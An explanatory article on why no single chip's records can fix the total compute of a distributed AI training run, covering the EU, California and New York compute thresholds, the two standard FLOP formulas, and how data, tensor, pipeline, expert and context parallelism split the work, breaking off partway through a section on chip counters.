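# Why no single chip can know the total compute of a distributed training run

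## What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by a law or an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). A developer who uses more operations than that to train a model takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. European Union law sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for this measure on the grounds that developers have been getting more capable models from ever larger training runs, and that many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good.

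Thousands of chips share the work of a training run large enough to reach a compute threshold, sometimes in several places and over many months. Each chip's records cover only its own part and could come from a modest run or an enormous one, so nobody can use them to work out the total or check a stated one. A chip can hold the total only if someone gathers the figures elsewhere and supplies it. This matters because some proposals for policing AI agreements rely on chips to report or cap large runs.

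### Basic terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. To train a model, a developer runs it on trillions of tokens, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition a chip performs is an operation, or FLOP, short for floating-point operation (floating point is the format computers use to store numbers with fractional parts).

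"Chip" here means an AI accelerator, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs, with its own memory and its own links to other chips. A cluster is a set of chips connected by fast links and managed as one machine. A training run is all the computation that goes into producing one trained model. It usually starts with pre-training, a long pass over a large and varied body of text that gives the model its general abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected data sets and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring process grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour answers that score well. Where a run begins and ends depends partly on the definition used, and the laws do not all use the same one.

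Total training compute is the number of operations that all the chips in a run perform over the whole run. The figure on a chip's specification sheet is a speed, in operations per second. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look nearly the same.

### The wording of the laws

The EU's AI Act attaches special duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model belongs to this class when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes in this total the computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material written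 by a model) and fine-tuning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in much of what that leaves open. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and they also explain how to treat doubtful cases.

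| Work | In the total? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes | The core of the count |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes | Samples that the developer throws away count too |
| Training older weights that the developer merges into the model or starts it from | Yes | The earlier compute carries over |
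| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No | It may look the same as any other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (trial attacks on the model) | No | Diagnosis adds no capability |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | The parent is the model that the new one learns to imitate |
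| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | A reward model grades answers in reinforcement learning |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | The chip does the same arithmetic twice |

The distillation row leaves out a lot of compute. A developer could spend 5 × 10^26 operations on a large parent model and 5 × 10^24 on a small model trained to imitate it, and the small model would stay under the European threshold. If the parent generates private training text for the small model, the synthetic-data rule seems to count the compute used to generate that text, but not the compute used to train the parent.

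The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, whether before or after release, so the total can keep growing for as long as the developer keeps training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model takes on the duties of a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

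California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its definition of a frontier model requires training with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the figure as cumulative. The definition has no equivalent of the European Commission's detailed rules on synthetic data, merged weights or recomputation, so the same model could have somewhat different totals under EU and California rules.

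New York's RAISE Act, as amended and signed on 27 March 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*, which cites the law firm Cooley. Both states also apply a revenue test of $500 million a year, which singles out large companies and does not affect the count of operations.

The 10^26 figure appeared earlier in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters. That rule covered machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations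 a second. It was the closest any of these texts came to a rule about a building, and it concerned speed. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at its full theoretical rate, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The order had no rule that counted a cluster's total operations over its life.

All four texts count training compute per model. If a developer trains a model for two months in one data centre and another month in a second, the compute from both sites counts toward the same total. A data centre or chip used to train four models in a year contributes to four separate totals, and none of the training thresholds applies to the sum of its work over that year.

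### Two ways to calculate the total

The Commission lets developers estimate the total by any sound method and describes two that are in wide use. One starts from the model:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

The other starts from the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

C is the total number of operations. The peak rate is the number of operations per second a chip could do under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training operations. Chips never reach the peak in practice because they wait for data, memory and each other.

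The 6 comes from counting the operations that use one parameter when the model processes one token. Most of the parameters in a model's layers are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. On the way forward through the model, the chip multiplies each of these matrices by a list of numbers that represents the token at that point. Each parameter is multiplied once, and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter.

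Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes two more products of the same size. The first carries the error signal back through the matrix to the previous layer, using two operations per parameter. In the second, the chip combines the error signal with the layer's original inputs to get a correction for each parameter and adds it to the corrections from other tokens, which takes two more operations. Together with the two from the forward pass, that makes six operations per parameter for each token. The chip updates the parameters only once per batch, and a batch in a large run holds millions of tokens, so the update adds very little computation per token.

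An invented training run, which will serve as the example from here on, shows both formulas at work. The model has 10^12 parameters (one trillion) and trains on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens (16.7 trillion). The first formula gives

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

The run uses 32,768 chips. Each has a peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second, close to the 9.89 × 10^14 that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100, and a utilisation of 40%. So each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run lasts about 88 days, or 7.63 × 10^6 seconds, and the second formula gives

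32,768 × 7.63 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 10^26 operations.

Each chip does, on average, about 3.05 × 10^21 operations over the 88-day run, or 0.003% of the total. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and one chip's work over the run is about a thirtieth of that. A single chip running at the same useful rate would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^26 operations. The cluster has a peak of 3.3 × 10^19 operations a second, so it would have been a factor of three below the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, even though the model it produced would have been right at the order's 10^26 threshold.

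### When the two results differ

The formulas agree in the example because the numbers were chosen to make them agree. On real runs they can give different results, and some of the reasons also affect what a chip's own counter would show.

Utilisation is the least certain input. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model whose published description gives 370,000 H100 hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 35%, which is no less plausible for a real run, the same hours would give about 4.6 × 10^23. Chip hours are easy to log, but converting them to operations also requires the utilisation rate, which the log may not contain.

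Recomputation causes a more systematic gap. During the forward pass, a chip produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass will need. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Discarding all of them requires a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The chips in the example run would then execute about 1.33 × 10^26 operations, of which the Commission counts 10^26, so even a perfectly accurate hardware counter would exceed the legal total by a third.

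Many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The hardware formula therefore needs the peak rate for the number format the run used. Using the rate for the wrong format can roughly double or halve the result.

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates training compute for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some blocks of parameters, so the formula should use only the active parameters. If an eighth of the parameters are active, using the full number would overstate the total almost eightfold.

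The formula also leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. The Commission's footnote on when attention can safely be ignored compares text length with the number of parameters. The comparison should be with the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), as in *Scaling laws for neural language models*, the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula. A model with 10^12 parameters might have 128 layers and a width of about 25,500. Attention would then add less than 3% to the total on texts of 8,000 tokens and roughly 40% on texts of 128,000 tokens.

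Synthetic data can cause a larger error in the model-based formula than any of this, if the developer counts only the tokens that the model trained on. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and the Commission wants the total to include generating all 100. Generating text takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. Suppose the samples are equally long and the model being trained writes them itself. Generating all 100 then takes 200 units of compute, and training once on the 10 it keeps takes 60. Applied to the training tokens, the formula would count only 60 of the 260 units. Reinforcement learning is much the same, because each update relies on large amounts of generated text, so the formula has probably become less accurate as that stage of training has grown.

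The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 10^26 for the example run could be within the rules if the real total was between 0.7 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26.

### Who reports the total, and how large it is today

All these estimates come from developers. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25, or of learning that a model will cross it. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains the method. The Commission expects developers to make a first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, reasoning that they must plan the run before reserving that much hardware. California's SB 53 also starts from what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as an approach based on trusting developers to design their own risk practices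 and publish the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

Rijo writes that legislators favour compute because it is "easy to count and hard to fake". It is fair to call compute easy to count if the person counting works for the developer and can see the plan, the schedule and the logs of every cluster. The claim that it is hard to fake is much weaker, because someone outside the company has no independent reading of the total to compare with the reported one. How hard the total is to fake depends on whether such a reading can exist.

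In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, co-wrote the 2020 paper behind the factor of 6. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that people outside the company had generally overestimated its training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The clarification matters because California's law does not count pre-training alone.

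"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations. He had earlier guessed that the initial training of the mid-sized Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and he now considered what could explain a real number four times lower: a different number format, lower utilisation, fewer active parameters and fewer tokens per parameter. Those are the inputs of the two formulas, and an outsider has to guess nearly all of them.

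Developers usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage. He argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers use 10^25 instead, though it says this would probably cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. In Europe, the complaint is that the threshold is too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold because tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Whether the threshold is raised or lowered, the developer would still add up the work of all its chips and report the sum.

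## How data, tensor and pipeline parallelism divide a run

That sum has thousands of terms because no single chip has the memory or speed to train a large model. Developers must divide the training text, the model or both, and each method gives a chip different things to store, compute and exchange.

### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times: a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the parameters. The backward pass computes a correction for each parameter, called its gradient. A chip rarely has room for all its text at once. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip processes a portion at a time and adds up the gradients. After the last portion, a rule called the optimiser uses the accumulated gradients to update every parameter, and the next step starts from the new values.

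Suppose each step of the example run uses a batch of 16,384 texts of 4,096 tokens each, or 67 million tokens in total. The Chinese company Moonshot used the same batch size for the trillion-parameter model described in its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). This is a large batch; Avesani and colleagues give 1 to 10 million tokens as the usual range. At this batch size, the run takes about 249,000 steps of just under 31 seconds each.

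The example model is far too large for one chip. At two bytes each, its 10^12 parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB), and an H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Training also needs room for the gradients and, with the usual optimisers, for two running averages per parameter. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter when everything is in 32-bit numbers. For the example model that is 16 TB, the memory of 200 H100s, before counting the activations that the chips keep for the backward pass. So the developer has to split the model across chips. The developer also splits the text to save time, because a single chip would need thousands of years for the run even if it had unlimited memory.

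### Data parallelism

In the simplest form of data parallelism, each chip holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and works on its own part of the batch. It runs the forward and backward passes without communicating with the other chips, so its gradients reflect only its own part. The replicas would become different models if each updated itself from those gradients alone, so the chips first perform an all-reduce, which gives every chip in a group the sum or average of the gradients they all held. Each replica then makes the same update, and the copies stay identical.

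In the simplest all-reduce, every chip sends all its gradients to every other chip. For large exchanges, software often arranges the chips in a ring, where each chip sends only to the next and receives only from the previous one. Each chip divides its gradients into as many pieces as there are chips. The table shows three chips, A, B and C, with one number standing for each piece. A sends to B, B to C and C to A, and bold marks the piece that has just changed.

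| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Round 1 | 1, 2, **12** | **5**, 5, 6 | 7, **13**, 9 |
| Round 2 | 1, **15**, 12 | 5, 5, **18** | **12**, 13, 9 |
| Round 3 | **12**, 15, 12 | 5, **15**, 18 | 12, 13, **18** |
| Round 4 | 12, 15, **18** | **12**, 15, 18 | 12, **15**, 18 |

In round 1, A sends its first piece, B its second and C its third, and each receiver adds the incoming number to its own. In round 2, each chip passes on the sum it has just made, and the next chip adds its own number. Each chip now has one finished total: 15 on A, 18 on B and 12 on C. These two rounds are called the reduce-scatter. In rounds 3 and 4, called the all-gather, the chips pass the finished totals around the ring, and each receiver overwrites its old number instead of adding to it. All three chips end with 12, 15 and 18, which they divide by three to get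 the averages.

The same procedure works for any number of replicas. With R replicas and S bytes of gradients on each chip, a piece is S/R bytes. Reduce-scatter takes R − 1 rounds, all-gather takes another R − 1, and each chip sends one piece per round, a count that *Optimizing Network Performance for Distributed DNN Training on GPU Clusters* (2019) also gives. Each chip therefore sends

2 × (R − 1) × S/R = 2(R − 1)/R × S bytes

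and receives the same amount. As R grows, (R − 1)/R approaches 1 and the traffic levels off near 2S. Adding replicas means more rounds but smaller pieces, and the two effects nearly cancel. In the example run, S is 15.6 GB, because each chip holds only part of a replica and averages gradients only for that part.

| Replicas (R) | Sent by each chip per step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 GB |
| 4 | 23.4 GB |
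| 16 | 29.3 GB |
| 64 | 30.8 GB |
| 256 | 31.1 GB |
| 1,024 | 31.2 GB |

With the crude method, each chip in a group of 256 would send about 4,000 GB. The survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) cites a 2009 proof that no all-reduce can use bandwidth more efficiently than the ring does.

The ring is slow for small messages because it takes 510 rounds for 256 replicas, and each round has a fixed start-up delay. For these messages, the software may arrange the chips in a tree instead. The sums travel up to one chip at the root and the result travels back down, which takes about 16 rounds for the same group. The average traffic per chip is the same, though chips in the middle of the tree handle more than those at its ends. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a recent Chinese open-weight model, describes another method for part of the gradients.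 Each chip sends pieces directly to all the others, and the receivers add them in 32-bit numbers to avoid a build-up of rounding errors. The number of messages a chip handles therefore depends on the method as well as the number of replicas.

After the all-reduce, a chip has a set of averages that is the same size whether two replicas contributed or a thousand. It never receives the other replicas' texts or any record of how many operations they performed. The program on the chip has the size of its group, which the ring needs to run, but that number comes from the software that set up the job.

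Data parallelism needs this exchange only once per step, so replicas are the easiest part of a run to place at different sites. But Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that a run can use no more replicas than there are texts in a batch, and that well before that limit each replica may have too little work to use its chips efficiently.

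Plain data parallelism also wastes memory, since every replica stores the same optimiser data. Most large runs now shard this data, so each replica stores the running averages for only its own slice of the parameters. Reduce-scatter already leaves each chip with the finished gradients for one slice. The chip updates that slice, and the all-gather then distributes new parameters instead of gradients, so the traffic stays about the same. Developers can shard the gradients and the parameters too. For a model of a billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, Foreman gives 16 GB per chip without sharding, 8 + 8/N GB with sharded optimiser data on N chips, and 16/N GB with everything sharded. With 256 chips, the two sharded figures are just over 8 GB and about 0.06 GB. In the fully sharded version, no chip permanently holds a whole replica. The chips collect each layer's parameters from one another shortly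 before they need them and discard them afterwards, which adds traffic.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer and gives each piece to a different chip. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) introduced the version that most later systems follow. It relies on the pairs of matrices that make up much of a language model. The model multiplies the input by a first matrix, A, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix, B.

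In a small example, the input is (1, 2) and a non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero. Real models tend to use smoother functions. Matrix A has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and matrix B has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The developer cuts A by columns and B by rows, so each of two chips holds one column of A and one row of B.

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column of A | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
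| Input times that column | 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1 | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 |
| After the non-linear function | 1 | 5 |
| Row of B | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Partial sum | 1 × (2, 1) = (2, 1) | 5 × (1, 3) = (5, 15) |
| After the all-reduce | (7, 16) | (7, 16) |

The all-reduce adds the two partial sums to get the layer's output, (7, 16), which both chips then hold as the input to the next part of the model. The chips do not need to communicate between the two matrix multiplications.

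The order of the cuts matters. If the developer cut A by rows, chip 1 would get (3, 1) and chip 2 would get (−2, 4), and the correct intermediate result would be their sum, (1, 5). Applying the non-linear function before adding them would turn the −2 into 0 and give (3, 5), which is wrong. So the chips would need an extra all-reduce to combine their numbers before the function, in addition to the one after the second matrix.

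Attention can also be divided among chips, because it consists of separate units called heads, and each chip can take some of them. A layer has one attention block and one two-matrix block. Each block needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, for a total of four per layer for every portion of text. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tensor parallelism inside a single server, where typically eight chips are connected by links much faster than the network between servers.

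A chip in an eight-way tensor group receives the full input to its layers but holds only an eighth of each large matrix. It performs the operations for that eighth, sends out its partial sums and receives the combined sums. It never receives the rest of each matrix or any information about other replicas or the layers that other groups hold, so these exchanges don't give it the size of the whole model.

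Chips in a tensor group duplicate some of their arithmetic. For a few small operations, such as rescaling the numbers between blocks, Shoeybi and colleagues have every chip in the group do the same calculation, because that is quicker than sending the result around. *DeepSeek-V4* describes something similar for optimiser updates, which some groups of replicas repeat to save memory. This duplicated work is small compared with the main matrix multiplications, but adding up every chip's operation counter would count it several times. Recomputed activations have the same effect on a larger scale.

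### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism cuts the model between layers. The first stage, a chip or group of chips, holds the first few layers, the next stage holds the following few, and so on. Each stage receives activations from the stage before it, runs its own layers and sends the results on. In the backward pass, the error signal travels through the stages in reverse.

If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would work at a time. With four stages, each would be idle for three-quarters of the step, or 1 − 1/p for p stages, as *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) notes. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reduced this idle time by splitting the batch into micro-batches and sending them through one after another, so that stage 1 can start on the second micro-batch while stage 2 works on the first.

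Call the time that one stage spends on one micro-batch a slot. With four stages and twelve micro-batches, stage 1 works in slots 1 to 12. Stage 4 has to wait for the first micro-batch to reach it, so it works in slots 4 to 15. The forward pass takes 15 slots, and each stage is busy for 12 of them. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. With m micro-batches and p stages, the pass takes m + p − 1 slots and each stage is idle for p − 1 of them, so the idle share is

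(p − 1)/(m + p − 1).

With four pipeline stages and twelve micro-batches, the idle time is 3/15, or 20%, of the total time. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. Narayanan and colleagues divide it by the working time instead, so their formula, (p − 1)/m for p stages and m micro-batches, gives 25% for the same case.

Huang and colleagues found the loss negligible when there were at least four micro-batches per stage. "Negligible" is generous, since the formula still gives a loss of nearly 20% at that point for a long pipeline. In their tests, a language model ran 3.5 times as fast on four times as many chips.

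Using more micro-batches reduces the idle share but can take more memory. In GPipe's schedule, every micro-batch finishes its forward pass before any backward pass begins, so a stage has to store activations for all of them. Later schedules alternate between forward and backward passes, so a stage never holds activations for more than p micro-batches. Narayanan and colleagues also tried giving each chip several separate groups of layers, for example layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4. Using two groups per chip halves the idle time but doubles the traffic between stages.

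A middle stage holds its own layers and exchanges data only with its neighbours. It receives activations as a table with one row per token and one column per unit of the model's width. Avesani and colleagues explain that this table keeps the same shape from the first layer to the last, so its size doesn't show how many layers come before or after. The first stage has the tokens and the last stage has the prediction errors, but neither has the parameters of the stages in between.

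### Expert and context parallelism

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which are blocks of its parameters, on different chips. In each layer that has experts, a small component called a router picks the experts for every token, the tokens are sent to the chips that hold those experts, and the results come back for the next layer. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token. Its developers spread each layer's experts over 16 chips, 24 to a chip. If the router spread the work evenly, each chip would process one expert assignment for every two tokens its group handled. In practice the spread is uneven, so two identical chips can perform different numbers of operations in the same step. Each chip receives only the tokens meant for its own experts, so it has no count of the tokens in the whole batch.

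Context parallelism divides a single long text among several chips. Each chip holds one continuous stretch and does most of the computation for it alone. Only attention requires chips to exchange data across the boundaries, because earlier tokens may be on another chip, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). A chip's own token count therefore understates the length of the text. Developers often turn this method on partway through a run. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes four-way context parallelism for the phase that extended the model to longer texts. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), another family of open models, pre-trained on texts of 8,000 tokens without context parallelism and left it for a later stage. What a chip holds and computes can therefore change during a run.

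### The layout of the example run

The example run combines 8-way tensor parallelism, a 16-stage pipeline and 256 replicas. Narayanan and colleagues give the general rule that the number of chips is the product of the three, and here

8 × 16 × 256 = 32,768 chips.

The model has 128 layers and a width of about 25,500. Each stage holds eight layers on one server, and the server's eight chips split every matrix in those layers. Sixteen servers hold one replica. A chip's share is 10^12/128, or about 7.8 billion parameters, which take 15.6 GB at two bytes each. Gradients accumulated in 32-bit numbers need another 31 GB. The optimiser data, including a more precise copy of the parameters, would need 94 GB, more than an H100 has, but sharding it across 256 replicas reduces each chip's portion to less than 0.4 GB. That leaves about 33 GB for activations, and the chips would probably have to recompute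 some of them.

In each step, a replica processes 64 of the batch's 16,384 texts, one per micro-batch. With 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, each chip is idle for 15/79 of the step, or 19%. The 40% utilisation assumed for this run includes that idle time, so the chips must average about 49% of their peak rate while they are working. Each chip performs about 1.2 × 10^16 useful operations per step.

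The three kinds of parallelism exchange very different amounts of data. At two bytes per value, the activations for one text take up about 209 megabytes at any point between layers. For each text, a chip takes part in 32 tensor all-reduces, and a middle stage also sends the activations forward and an error signal of the same size backward. The table shows how much data a chip in a middle stage sends if the software uses the simplest version of each exchange.

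| Exchange | Chips involved | Times per step | Sent by one chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor all-reduce | The 8 in one server | 2,048 | about 750 GB |
| Pipeline transfers | Matching chips in the stages before and after | 128 | about 27 GB |
| Gradient all-reduce | 256, one from each replica | 1 | about 31 GB |

Kimi K2's servers had network links of 400 gigabits a second for each chip, or 50 GB a second. At that speed, the tensor traffic alone would take 15 seconds, half the step, while the gradients would take well under one second. This is why the tensor groups stay inside servers and the replicas can be further apart. The pipeline transfers can also be made much smaller, because all eight chips in a stage hold the same activations after an all-reduce. Each chip can send an eighth of them, and the next server can put them back together.

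If each all-reduce uses a single ring, a chip in a middle stage exchanges messages directly with only six others: two in its own server, two in the neighbouring stages and two in other replicas. It does not communicate directly with the remaining 32,761 chips in the run.

### Layouts of real runs

Real layouts vary a lot, even for models of similar size. Narayanan and colleagues' 2021 benchmark used a model with the same number of layers and almost the same width as the example. Falcon-180B's layout comes from Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open 65-billion-parameter model unrelated to Kimi K2. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cover two models from the Korean company SK Telecom. In the table, a dash means the run did not use the method, and a copy is a full set of the model's parameters.

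| Run | Tensor | Pipeline | Expert | Copies | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 8 | 16 | – | 256 | 32,768 |
| 2021 benchmark | 8 | 64 | – | 6 | 3,072 |
| Falcon-180B | 8 | 8 | – | 64 | 4,096 |
| LLM360 K2 | 8 | 4 | – | 15 | 480 |
| Kimi K2 | – | 16 | 16 | Flexible | Any multiple of 256 |
| A.X K1 | – | 16 | 8 | 8, later 12 | 1,024, later 1,536 |
| A.X K2 | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 |

The 2021 benchmark split each copy of its trillion-parameter model across 512 chips, so each chip held about 2 billion parameters, a quarter of what a chip holds in the example run. The two models are nearly the same size, so the difference comes from the layout.

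Kimi K2 is the closest modern comparison. It has 1.04 trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, both close to the example. But it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, so its pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the example's total. Mistakenly using all its parameters in the formula would give 9.7 × 10^25, just below the American thresholds. Each copy of the model is split across 256 chips, with 16 pipeline stages and 16-way expert parallelism. Parameters and gradients take about 6 TB per copy, and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives about 30 GB per chip for everything except activations.

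Moonshot's engineers chose this layout so that they could train on any number of eight-chip servers divisible by 32, depending on what was available, and they used it for both small and large experiments. Each chip holds the same share of the parameters whether the run uses 256 chips or 2,560, but its share of the optimiser data shrinks as servers are added, until it takes up almost no room. When there are few servers, the engineers can move some of the optimiser data to the servers' ordinary memory. The report's description of the training cluster does not give the total number of chips.

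Tensor parallelism has become less common as chips have gained memory and more models have become mixtures of experts. Neither A.X K1 nor A.X K2 needed it. A.X K2 was trained on B200 chips, which have more memory than the H200s used for A.X K1, so its developers could halve the number of pipeline stages and reduce idle time. *K2-Horizon* has no pipeline because its developers had found with an earlier model that the idle time outweighed the memory savings. They use 8-way tensor and expert parallelism inside each server and fully sharded data parallelism across the rest of the cluster.

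Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is older but closer in scale to the example run. Epoch AI estimates that its training used around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. Foreman gives the length as 54 days and reports 419 failures, about one every three hours. With failures this frequent, the set of chips may change during a run. For large runs on Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, Foreman recommends reserving spare servers and swapping them in when others fail. A replacement chip takes over a position in the layout without having done that position's earlier work.

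The number of replicas can also change during a run. SK Telecom started training A.X K1 on 1,024 chips and expanded to 1,536 after several days so that it could complete the planned compute on schedule. Each replica used 128 chips, so the run grew from eight replicas to twelve and had twelve for most of its 73 days.

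## What one chip can measure and why it does not fix the total

A chip's local view is everything it can record: the operations it performs, the contents of its memory, its timing and power, and the messages it sends and receives. These records are accurate enough to estimate the chip's own operation count to within a few per cent. The run's total compute also depends on how many other chips took part and how many operations each performed, and a single chip's records contain only limited evidence of either.

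### What a chip can record

Nvidia's data-centre chips do most of their training arithmetic in tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), each of the H100's processing units can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers in its tensor cores, compared with 256 on 32-bit numbers in its ordinary circuits. The paper argues that anyone monitoring a large fleet can watch the tensor cores alone, because the operations this misses are fewer than the normal measurement error. An H100 has 132 of these units and runs at up to about 1.83 billion cycles a second, so its peak rate is

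132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second,

which is the figure the European Commission uses.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could meter clock cycles and sign the readings. The cycle count alone shows how long a chip ran, which gives an upper limit on its operations. Multiplying that limit by the average share of tensor-core capacity in use gives an estimate of the number it performed.

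Chips can also count instructions, but someone has to convert these counts into operations. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) uses an Nvidia counter that records how many tensor instructions a chip has executed. The number of operations in each instruction depends on the size of the blocks it multiplies. For example, multiplying a 16-by-8 block by an 8-by-8 block takes 2 × 16 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 operations, and doubling the shared dimension doubles the number of operations. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small, low-power devices, counts each tensor instruction on one generation of Nvidia chips as 2,048 operations. It counts an ordinary addition or multiplication as one operation and a fused instruction, which does both, as two.

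The available counters vary between chips. *Pagoda* had to take these measurements on a workstation chip because its small devices lacked some of the counters. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), which uses 20 counters to find bottlenecks in AI software, reports that one of them is missing on the newer chip it tested.

Another method needs no hardware counter at all. A chip works through a series of small programs called kernels, many of which multiply one matrix by another. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations, so a log of the matrix shapes is enough to calculate the count. In the example run, a chip's piece of the first matrix in a two-matrix block has 25,500 rows and 12,750 columns. Multiplying one text of 4,096 tokens by it takes

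2 × 4,096 × 25,500 × 12,750 ≈ 2.7 × 10^12 operations,

which is five or six milliseconds of work.

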